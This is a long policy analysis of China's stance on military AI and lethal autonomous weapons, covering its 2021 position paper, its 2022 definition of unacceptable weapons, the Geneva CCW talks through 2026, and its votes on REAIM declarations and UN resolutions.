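Chinese military strategists at the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology expect AI weapons to become increasingly important in future wars, and perhaps decisive, according to an analysis by Elsa Kania that Brookings published in 2020. They study American strategy and weapons closely to inform their own assessments. Their job is to keep the PLA from losing an arms race, so they have a reason to see one already under way.

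The National University of Defense Technology both studies and builds technology. In early 2018 it set up two centres for AI and unmanned systems, which together had more than 200 research staff within a year, by Gregory Allen's count. Allen also cites an article from the Central Military Commission's joint command centre on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The article says the victory showed AI's "enormous potential" in combat command.

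None of this rules out an interest in limits, and the PLA scholar who spoke to Allen did discuss arms control, though in private. The evidence is also several years old, and military thinking may have changed as the weapons moved beyond research. Judging by the public material, the academies are the better guide to what the PLA wants from AI, and the universities to what China might accept in negotiations.

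### Do these papers show official thinking?

One view is that the institutes try out ideas for the state. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". If the other side reacts badly to a proposal, Beijing can say that it came from professors. The ministries' commissions to CISS, Fu's career and the latitude that Mokry observed Beijing giving its experts all fit this view.

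An official dialogue on AI is the proposal that the government most clearly took up. CAICT suggested one in 2018, and Fu asked for one in 2020. The Chinese and American governments held the first meeting in 2024, then let the talks lapse. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the talks to resume, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to restart them. The experts may have influenced this decision, since their proposals came first, but American officials wanted talks too, so both governments may already have had the idea in mind.

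A more sceptical view is that these papers are mainly for foreigners. Much of the writing is in English, and some of it first appeared in American outlets or with American partners. CISS also promotes its work abroad. Its representatives discussed confidence-building measures with the UN's disarmament research institute at the REAIM summit in February 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026). A foreigner who reads only these papers will think China's military AI is more restrained than the five-year plans suggest. Some American critics also argue that China uses AI dialogue to gain time to catch up, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

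On some points, Chinese readers get the same message as foreign ones, which suggests that it is not only for export. CAICT wrote its clause for a Chinese audience. Four scholars, two of them from CISS, published *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in a Chinese-language journal (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares arms control, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and technical norms, and concludes that no single approach will prevail soon, which is close to what Fu had told American readers about a ban. Fu also told a forum at Tsinghua that the weaponization of AI was "inevitable" and that an international committee should draw up norms for it, the South China Morning Post reported.

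A Chinese news site interviewed Yang Yi, of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, at the Xiangshan Forum in 2018 for the article *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势* ("AI creates a wholly new mode of combat") (Yang Tiehu, 2018). She described the military use of AI as the general trend and AI as a "multiplier" of military power, though she also expected it to alter strategic stability.

Both views probably hold for different parts of this work. The same essay can reassure an American reader and give a Chinese diplomat an idea to use later. The experts' link to the PLA is weaker. Qi writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact", without giving an example, and says that the next step is to bring their ideas into military decisions. The summary of the China–Europe talks recommends inviting defence officials as observers. Both recommendations would be less necessary if the generals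 were already acting on these proposals.

Officials also have reason to be cautious about measures that go beyond official dialogue, which commits Beijing to little more than a meeting. Advance notice of deployments, or proof that an operator really controls a weapon, would require the PLA to reveal how it operates, and the Foreign Ministry cannot order it to do that. Experts can propose such measures freely because their proposals do not bind the PLA.

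## The 2021 position paper on military AI

On 13 December 2021, Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. In it, the Chinese government presented to other governments the aim of avoiding an AI arms race, which had appeared in the CAICT clause three years earlier. Xinhua reported that Li called the paper China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

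The paper covers military AI in general, while the CCW's expert group deals only with autonomous weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the paper among the conference's working papers, which are not binding.

### The eight headings

| Heading | What China asks for | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic security** | Countries, especially major ones, should use military AI prudently, not seek "absolute military advantage", and avoid miscalculation and escalation. | Request to all countries |
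| **Military policy** | Countries may develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence, but must never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. | Request to all countries, plus a statement of what China opposes |
| **Law and ethics** | Countries should obey the laws of war, follow national or regional ethical norms, reduce unintended casualties and prevent misuse. | Request to all countries |
| **Technological security** | Countries should make AI more reliable, keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and restrict the military use of AI data. | Request to all countries |
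| **Research and development** | Countries should show more "self-restraint" in AI research, hold people responsible for what AI does, and train operators. | Request to all countries |
| **Risk management** | Countries should regulate military AI by tier and category, avoid using dangerous technology too early, and limit its spread. | Request to all countries |
| **Rule-making** | Countries should hold talks, consult companies and researchers, and work towards a universal international regime. | Aim, with a request to talk |
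| **International cooperation** | Developed countries should help developing ones to govern AI, and countries should remove barriers to technology. | Request, partly to developed countries only |

None of the eight points in the paper contains a commitment by China or the word "China". The paper's calls on "countries" include China, and a government that asks everyone for prudence invites criticism if it is reckless. But before other states could criticize China on those grounds, they would have to agree on what prudence requires.

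The paper comes closest to a promise under military policy, where the Foreign Ministry wrote that "we oppose" using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. This states China's attitude to such conduct but does not commit China to refrain from it. Even a commitment in these terms would not cover the most likely war, one over Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would not accept that an AI-assisted attack on the island violated another country's sovereignty.

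Megha Pardhi, an analyst at India's Takshashila Institution, wrote in Asia Times that the line about never using AI to start a war sounds like China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Violations would be harder to identify with AI, however. Other states would know at once if China broke the nuclear pledge, but a state that starts a war usually calls it self-defence, and AI may only have helped with the planning.

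Some of the paper's requests add little to China's existing obligations. As Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China is a party to Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the laws of war that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The phrase "national or regional ethical norms" lets each government apply its own norms.

Complying with the request to restrict the military use of AI data would require much more of Beijing, because the 2017 plan ordered civilian and military researchers to share their results. The ministry did not explain which data it meant. Pardhi pointed out that an army can use a model that someone else trained on civilian data, so a rule about military data alone would not cover that model.

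### What it would take to test four of the phrases

The paper's introduction lists preventing an arms race as one of several benefits of regulation. To tell whether a race was under way, states would have to agree on what counts as one and publish comparable figures. The day after Li's submission, Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at CISS, observed that writers use "AI arms race" both for a rush to build AI into weapons and for competition over research money and talent. He reported that the Pentagon's spending on AI had risen from about $600 million in 2016 to $927 million in 2020, but gave no figure for the PLA. Even with figures for both militaries, an outsider would see only that both had increased their spending, and would still have to work out which was reacting to the other.

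"Absolute military advantage" is harder to test, because the ministry did not set a threshold for it. A state with twice as many autonomous drones as its rival could say that its advantage was large but not absolute. The request is also about "seeking" such an advantage, so testing compliance would require evidence of intent. A narrower rule would be clearer, such as a ban on using AI to find and target another state's nuclear missiles. Zhu listed AI that identifies missile silos among the threats to strategic stability. Compliance with such a ban would still be hard to verify.

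The idea appeared before the 2021 paper, in Li's (2020) speech to the Conference on Disarmament, *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*, which criticized the pursuit of "exclusive strategic advantage" in cyberspace and outer space. When Li presented the 2021 paper, he addressed "great powers" in particular, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. China repeated the phrase in its 2025 submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, again next to a reference to legitimate defence.

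This wording suits a country that is catching up, because it restrains the strongest military power first and leaves the others free to seek an ordinary advantage. Some PLA writers openly sought one. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter published three days after Li's submission, summarized an article by a researcher at the PLA's National Defense University. The researcher wanted the PLA to use the strengths of its unmanned systems against the weaknesses of an enemy's, and to change war's "rules of the game" in China's favour.

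The ministry wrote that weapons "must be under human control", but on the ability to suspend them it asked only that "efforts must be made", so a state that tried and failed to build a reliable off switch would have met the second request.

CNA also described an article on a PLA website that called for drones at sea to be able to act independently if they lost contact with other forces. If jamming cut off a drone while it was hunting for a ship, it could fly home, or it could carry on and attack with nobody able to suspend it. The article is about tactics and is not official policy, but any rule on suspension would have to settle this case. Testers would need to know what a weapon does when it loses its link and at what point a person has to approve an attack. They would also need trial records or access to the software.

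In a July 2022 working paper, China (2022) dropped the softer wording and wrote that people must be able to suspend acceptable autonomous weapons "at any time". The same text lets each country choose its own measures and how to carry them out. Mako argues that China, like other major powers, reveals so little about its weapons reviews that compliance rests mainly on each state's self-assessment.

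The call for "self-restraint" in research does not specify which research to avoid. An army could claim restraint after cancelling one project in a hundred, and foreigners would probably never hear of the project. A list of research to avoid might resemble the expert proposals that Zhu said he had seen, which generally included bans on machines that evolve by themselves and attack people, and on AI in nuclear weapons.

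Chinese military policy was moving away from the self-restraint that the position paper requested. In 2020 Beijing set a goal of speeding up the PLA's intelligentization by 2027, according to testimony by Stokes (2024). Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, described significant Chinese investment in robotics and swarming. Neither the goal nor the investment violates that request, because it does not rule anything out.

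Li's 2020 speech was more concrete than the 2021 paper and included two proposals that the paper lacks. He proposed an authoritative international mechanism to assess the military uses of new technology, as a basis for negotiating rules. Other states could have checked whether this mechanism existed and whether China cooperated with it. He also wanted codes of conduct for scientists, and cited one that China had proposed for biologists.

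### Regulation without technology barriers

Under the last heading, the Foreign Ministry tied arms control to trade in technology. AI is dual-use, meaning the same chip can train a medical model or a targeting system. The ministry therefore argued that states should strengthen regulation but oppose "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security". It also said they should remove "man-made barriers" in science and protect every country's right to peaceful uses.

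The ministry did not name a country. Three days later, *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, used almost the same words to accuse the United States of drawing ideological lines, stretching the concept of national security and setting up technological barriers.

Other Chinese statements from those months show which barriers Beijing had in mind. In November 2021 China's UN envoy Geng Shuang said that export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, "are often abused" (Huang, *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful transfers*). In April 2022 the ministry called China "a victim" of blacklists and of blocked transfers of AI and semiconductors, in *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022). The United States had put SenseTime, then China's largest AI company,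 on an export blacklist in 2019, and it banned American investment in the company three days before Li submitted the position paper. The ministry had probably finished its draft before the investment ban, but the dispute over US restrictions was already years old.

China has a serious argument for linking the two subjects. In its April 2022 paper, the ministry cited the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, under which states accept limits on weapons and keep the right to use the science peacefully. Developing countries have little reason to support new controls that would also keep them from useful technology. The ministry also accepted that states may control exports and suggested UN talks on control lists that would apply to everyone.

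Britain, speaking also for France and the United States, disputed the legal basis, telling a UN committee that none of those treaties recognizes a right to technologies or sensitive materials, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*.

Military-civil fusion is a bigger problem for China's case, because an exporter cannot be sure that a chip sold to a Chinese university will stay in civilian use. Lee notes in *Overtaking on the Curve* that when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips in late 2022, it expressly cited limiting China's defence AI as a reason. The position paper offers no way to tell a justified control from an "overstretched" one. Under risk management, it even calls for states to limit the spread of military AI, a passage American officials could quote to defend their controls.

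### The five questions

| | 2021 position paper |
|---|---|
| **Does it name an arms race, and who causes it?** | It names an arms race as something to prevent, but gives no cause and blames no country. |
| **Does it include China's own forces?** | Only by implication, as one of the "countries". The PLA does not appear. |
| **Does it make a commitment?** | No |
| **Does it define its key terms?** | No. "Human control", "self-restraint" and "absolute military advantage" all lack definitions. |
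| **Does it provide for checking, transparency or a date?** | No. It asks countries to set up accountability mechanisms for AI, but not to report to one another. |

### How people received it

China Daily called the paper "another important effort" by China to lead international security governance. The party's People's Daily used the same phrase, judging by a summary from the Indian research centre CCAS. The shared wording suggests that both newspapers were following an official line.

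Some of the coverage made the paper sound stronger than it is. In its editorial, China Daily said countries should "avoid the weaponizing of AI" and called developing AI for military uses "the wrong path". The ministry wrote neither of these things and accepted that countries would keep developing advanced weapons. CGTN's *'Confidence-building measures' needed for military application of AI* (2022) linked the position paper to practical steps states can take to avoid an accidental war. The position paper calls for dialogue but proposes no specific steps of that kind.

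The harshest review, *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), from the technology news site The Next Web, called the position paper "gibberish" and criticized it for not restricting machines that choose their own targets and fire on them. The review overlooks the clause on human control, which would at least count against a weapon that nobody could stop. But its main criticism holds, because a gun that picks its own targets could satisfy every heading in the position paper as long as it had a working off switch.

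Pardhi thought that Beijing wanted to look responsible and perhaps feared that it could not catch up with other militaries. Common rules would then help China by slowing the militaries ahead of it. She also warned that the paper's caveats might make it meaningless, since so much military AI overlaps with civilian AI.

The best defence of the paper is that it was a first paper. Governments often agree on principles before they negotiate rules, and a list of hard limits might have prevented discussion in Geneva from starting. Zhu treated the paper as material for talks, to be read alongside the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. In a CISS report of January 2023, Zhu and two co-authors argued for putting "ethics first" and grouped the paper with American and NATO documents that also rely on soft rules. In July 2022, China invited "further discussions" based on the paper and described a class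 of autonomous weapons it would be willing to ban.

The Defence Ministry has also used the paper's language. In November 2023 its spokesman, Wu Qian, cited China's position papers at a press conference and said that weapons should always remain under human control. This is better evidence of the PLA's agreement than a Foreign Ministry text alone, although Wu's appeal, like the paper's, was addressed to all countries.

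The defence has weakened over time. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, was still asking the international community for prudence and for human control "at all times", as Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) records. China is not solely responsible for the lack of a treaty, since other military powers have also resisted one. But it could have said which research it would give up, or what its drones must do when they lose contact, without a treaty or anyone else's consent.

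## China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

In the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva, China has described a type of autonomous weapon and said it would support a treaty banning it, but few real weapons would fit the description. China's 2021 position paper did not name any weapon that states should ban.

### From a ban on use to two classes of weapon

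In April 2018 China's delegation told the GGE that it wanted a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The proposal covered only use, so states could apparently still have developed and built them.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a precedent for this. It prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and several countries kept large stocks for decades. A government with a stockpile can break such a ban overnight. But a ban on developing autonomous weapons would be very hard to check, because much of the same research goes into self-driving cars and delivery drones.

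In a position paper for the same session, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. On a strict reading, a weapon had to have all five to qualify. This narrow definition had made Gregory Allen suspicious.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the five features differently. In it, China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. The five features now describe only the unacceptable class:

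1. **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities further than people expected.

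An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

This went further than China's 2018 position, under which a weapon with only four of the five features fell outside the definition. China now accepted that states should at least regulate such a weapon.

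China cited the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a model for the ban. That protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production. China did not specify in 2022 whether its proposed ban would cover development. A ban that closely followed the laser protocol would resemble the ban on use that China suggested in 2018.

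### Does a weapon need all five features?

In paragraph 11 of its 2022 paper, China listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, but wrote that these characteristics "include but not limited to" the five. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 12, where China proposed a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics".

The list may only give examples, in which case a weapon could be unacceptable with only some of the features or for some other reason. The unacceptable class would then be larger than the proposed ban. But China also wrote that states should prohibit unacceptable weapons, so the proposed ban would leave out some weapons that, by China's own account, should be prohibited.

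The other reading of "not limited to" is that a weapon must have all five features and that negotiators could add a sixth. Each addition would then narrow the ban, because a weapon would have to meet one more condition.

The second reading better fits paragraph 12, in which China proposed a legal instrument. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, also read the five features as cumulative and found that China had kept to this threshold through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

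The proposed ban covers only weapons that have all five features, so a manufacturer could exempt a weapon by changing any one of them. The easiest change would often be to add a radio command that shuts the weapon down, even if its owner never meant to use it.

A weapon must have the fourth feature, indiscriminate killing, to fall under China's ban. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the ban would cover only weapons that are already illegal to use. A treaty could still be worth having, because it would state the rule clearly and could also stop transfers.

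Evolution "exceeding human expectations" is also hard to test for, because an inspector would have to predict something that people do not expect. China acknowledged part of this difficulty and encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

### Testing three weapons

The GGE worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still covers a weapon if a person set the type of target beforehand, or if it can be used to destroy equipment without killing anyone. China had argued in 2022 that the talks should cover only weapons built to kill.

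The definition in the rolling text determines which weapons the text covers, but does not itself ban them. The rest of the text prohibits some uses and recommends limits on others.

Three invented weapons show how far the two approaches differ.

- **A loitering munition that an operator can recall.** A drone with a warhead circles over a marked area for an hour and dives on any radar that matches its target library. It needs no approval to attack, but an operator watches it and can call it back until the final dive.
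- **A swarm that loses its link.** Twenty armed drones attack vehicles that an operator approves. If jamming cuts the link, they choose military trucks for themselves until their batteries run out 40 minutes later.
- **A self-learning gun with no off switch.** An armed robot guards a strip of land without supervision. Its makers programmed it to fire on people carrying weapons, but it keeps changing its own rules for recognizing them, in ways its makers did not foresee.

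| | Recallable munition | Swarm | Self-learning gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lethal** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **No human control during the whole task** | No | No, because an operator controls the first part | Yes |
| **Impossible to stop** | No | Only after the link fails | Yes |
| **Kills indiscriminately** | No | No | Not by design |
| **Evolves beyond expectations** | No | No | Yes |
| **Within China's proposed ban** | No | No | No, unless it stops distinguishing between targets |
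| **"Acceptable" to China** | Probably | No | No |
| **An autonomous weapon under the rolling text** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Use prohibited under the rolling text** | No, if it meets the laws of war | Only if its user cannot predict and limit its effects | Almost certainly |

The gun has four of the five features but escapes China's ban because it does not fire indiscriminately. If its learning went wrong and it began firing on farmers carrying tools, it might meet all five conditions, but only after people had died. The rolling text would apply earlier because it would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It would also require states not to manufacture weapons that they could not use lawfully.

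The swarm fits neither of the two categories China proposed. The ban would not cover it because it lacks several of the features that define an unacceptable weapon, and it does not count as acceptable because nobody can suspend it after the link fails. Many of the weapons that worry critics also fall between the two categories.

China's standard for stopping a weapon, however, is stricter than the draft's. Under the rolling text, states should make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or disable itself, so a timer in each drone might be enough. A timer alone would not meet China's standard, because its description of an acceptable weapon requires that people can suspend it.

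The munition is an example of the most common case. China's ban would not cover it, and China would let each country decide how to regulate it. The rolling text would also leave it legal, but would give all countries the same list of recommended limits, including limits on area, duration and types of target.

### Mako's criticism and China's reasons

Mako calls China's position "undeniably comfortable". He argues that because Beijing's definition requires all five features at once, it leaves out a wide range of autonomous weapons, including many that China is developing. He does not name these Chinese weapons. He also argues that using the excluded weapons could still violate the laws of war, for example if they failed to recognize civilians in a crowded street.

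Mako's other concern is responsibility. If the swarm hit a bus after losing its link, the operator could say he had never approved that target. The commander could say the drones had passed their tests, and the engineer could say the army had used them in the wrong place. In its 2022 paper, China asked for thorough training of the people who develop and use these weapons but did not say who should answer for a mistake. The December draft does require states to ensure that individuals are accountable, through a responsible chain of command.

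China had given its reasons for a narrow ban in the 2022 paper. An attack has several steps, from observing to deciding to acting, and a machine can carry out some of them alone without killing indiscriminately. A reconnaissance drone, for instance, may fly itself for hours without hurting anyone. A general ban could therefore weaken countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and even their right to use the technology peacefully. China also argued that because the technology is dual-use, broader talks would cause more disagreement among states and achieve less.

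This argument has some merit. Many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a missile may arrive too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot. A ban on every weapon that chooses its own targets would remove those guns and put crews at risk. According to Fudan University, Ambassador Shen Jian also told the UN talks of June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend". If he is right, rules for using these weapons would matter more than a ban on them.

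But this explains only why China opposes a broad ban, not why it would require all five features. States could ban weapons that both hunt people and cannot be stopped, without outlawing the guns on warships. In its own paper, China asked the GGE to distinguish weapons used against people from those used against equipment, and offensive weapons from defensive ones. Such a rule could draw on these distinctions, but China used neither in its proposed ban.

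| | 2022 working paper |
|---|---|
| **Does it name an arms race, and who causes it?** | No |
| **Does it include China's own forces?** | Only by implication, as the forces of one of the "countries" |
| **Does it make a commitment?** | No. China supports a ban on one class of weapon but does not promise to forgo that class in the meantime. |
| **Does it define its key terms?** | Partly. It describes both classes but leaves the tests for autonomy and evolution for later. |
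| **Does it provide for checking, transparency or a date?** | No. It suggests voluntary exchanges, such as case studies and workshops. |

### "When the conditions are mature"

China has repeatedly said it would support a binding treaty, but in recent years it has added a condition. In October 2024 its delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee that states needed to negotiate one "when conditions are ripe" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2024). The delegation hoped states would soon agree on "definition, characterization and scope", meaning what an autonomous weapon is and which weapons the rules would cover.

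A year later the phrase was "when the conditions are mature". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) says that states should seek consensus on "working characterisations" and on the scope of regulation before negotiations. A working characterization is easier to agree on than a definition because states can revise it later. If the change was deliberate, China had lowered its requirement a little, but it may just have been a drafter's choice of words.

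China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, does not mention a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In it, China supported more discussion in the GGE and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible". That same month, China abstained in a General Assembly committee vote on the subject.

China set no condition about timing in its 2022 paper, although it did call a definition the key to negotiating any practical controls. Governments reasonably want to know which of their weapons a treaty would affect before they agree to negotiate one, but negotiators often settle definitions during the negotiations. The countries that banned cluster munitions in 2008, for example, were still arguing at the final conference about which weapons counted.

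The formula also includes no test for whether conditions are mature, and China did not say who would decide. Because the CCW works by consensus, China can prevent negotiations for as long as it considers conditions immature. According to Mako, China's narrow criteria have helped keep states divided over definitions and scope, the subjects on which China wants agreement first.

### How the experts reached agreement in 2026

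The GGE had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. It had ten days of meetings left in 2026, five in March and five from 31 August to 4 September.

At the March session, In den Bosch said he had put "identify" back next to "select" in the definition because several delegations thought the two were separate steps, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). For example, a drone's camera may identify ten trucks before its software selects one to attack. In den Bosch also thanked China, Australia and the Philippines for paying for nine delegates to attend.

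The GGE adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday 5 September. The report included a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory committee the following week. He said the agreed elements also covered prohibitions, human judgement and control, and responsibility, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript.

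The agreed text was weaker than the December draft. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, but did not name the delegations. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian representatives had removed safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight. The Post's account, as relayed by NV, contains no accusation against China.

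China now had much of what it had asked for. States had agreed on a characterization and some prohibitions, though "without prejudice" to later discussions. If disagreement on these points had been the only obstacle, China could have told the preparatory committee that conditions were mature.

China's delegate welcomed the report and asked for "a mutually acceptable mandate for next step work". In its general statement the day before, China had supported new rules for emerging technologies, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the opening session. China left the phrase about mature conditions out of both statements, but unlike Sri Lanka, New Zealand and Austria, it did not call for treaty negotiations.

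Russia's delegate also wanted a mandate acceptable to all, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on these weapons. China supported new rules, which put it closer than Russia to the countries that wanted a treaty.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

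The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. That day, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. A clear majority supported the 2028 plan early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account shows how the proposal shrank in the closed meetings:

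| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| **Early in the week** | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| **Thursday evening** | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| **Friday night** | Work on an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
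| **Saturday, about 2:00** | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| **Saturday, by 3:30** | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The last change came after Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". States now have until 2028 to finish the work, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

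A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, while the CCW's members have agreed to write an instrument without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Any member, including China, can block that decision.

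### Did China's position move?

The best evidence that China was open to a new protocol comes from the Guardian's report on the conference. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes that report and lists China and Iran, alongside European and NATO states, among the countries that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol".

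The evidence is thin. Bot Mutiny quotes no Chinese delegate, and it lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, although all three are European members of NATO. "Willingness" may therefore mean anything from active support to being ready to go along with others. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the outcome and does not mention China.

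Willingness would not be new for China, either. It had suggested a ban in 2018 and a legal instrument in 2022, and in 2024 and 2025 it supported a binding treaty in principle. To show a real change, it would have had to drop its condition about timing or accept a ban on weapons with fewer than all five features in its definition. Its September statements left out the condition, but they lasted only a few minutes, so the omission is weak evidence of a new policy.

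The change on definitions is larger. In September, China joined the consensus on a characterization of autonomous weapons. Unless last-minute edits entirely replaced the December wording, that characterization is much broader than China's 2018 list. It affects what states will discuss but doesn't change what China has agreed to ban.

In March, Mako predicted small concessions on wording and no fundamental change, which is roughly what happened. He also expected China to repeat its condition throughout the year, but it did not do so in September.

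Russia's objections also meant that China never had to choose. China could have expressed willingness in November without risk, whether it sincerely wanted a protocol or was relying on Russia to stop it. It will have a better chance to show which was true when states begin drafting, because it will have to say whether it would ban a weapon like the self-learning gun before such a weapon has attacked the wrong people.

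## Declarations China signed and declined, and its votes at the United Nations

Unlike in Geneva, China has had to choose whether to endorse declarations at the REAIM summits on military AI and how to vote in the UN General Assembly. It endorsed the first REAIM declaration in 2023 and declined the next two. In the General Assembly's First Committee, it abstained from votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025 and on AI in nuclear command in 2025. The United States shifted further over the same period, from supporting UN resolutions on military AI to voting against them.

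### What the three REAIM texts asked for

The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023. China, the United States, the Netherlands and dozens of other countries signed its 25-point Call to Action, Courthouse News reported at the time. The signatories agreed to work to keep people responsible for military decisions made with AI, exchange good practices and draw up national principles (REAIM, 2023). They also accepted that an army could fall behind if it adopted AI too slowly, and could cause accidental harm if it adopted AI too early. None of the 25 points required a government to change its military programmes.

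The Blueprint for Action from Seoul (REAIM, 2024) was more specific, and the Pathways to Action from A Coruña, Spain (REAIM, 2026) was even more specific.

| | 2023 Call to Action | 2024 Blueprint for Action | 2026 Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
| **United States** | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |
| **Human role** | People stay responsible and accountable; some human oversight | Adds human judgement and control over the use of force | AI that advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it |
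| **Nuclear weapons** | Not mentioned | Human control over decisions to use them | Not mentioned |
| **Legal reviews of weapons** | Not mentioned | States should develop procedures | States should conduct the reviews |
| **Sharing information** | Good practices and lessons learnt | The same, plus confidence-building measures | National policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review; possible visits and crisis communications |
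| **Inside each government** | National frameworks and principles | National oversight, testing and training | Audit trails, incident reports and an official responsible for military AI |

Much of the Blueprint was close to China's position. It lists an arms race among the risks of military AI, which the Call does not. It also says that measures to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors" should not cut off fair access to civilian AI, much as China had asked in 2021. So Beijing probably objected to particular clauses, or to endorsing another group's text at all.

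The clause on nuclear weapons is the most obvious possible reason China declined to endorse the Blueprint. It says states should keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, which covers more than the decision itself. For example, a computer might combine radar and satellite data and warn a president that missiles are on their way. The president still decides whether to fire back, but the warning informs that decision, so under the Blueprint people should also be involved in producing the warning.

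GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) attributed China's refusal to this clause. But two months after Seoul, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China did not object in principle to the core of the clause. It may have objected to the wider wording about "informing" a decision, which could affect how the PLA builds its early-warning systems.

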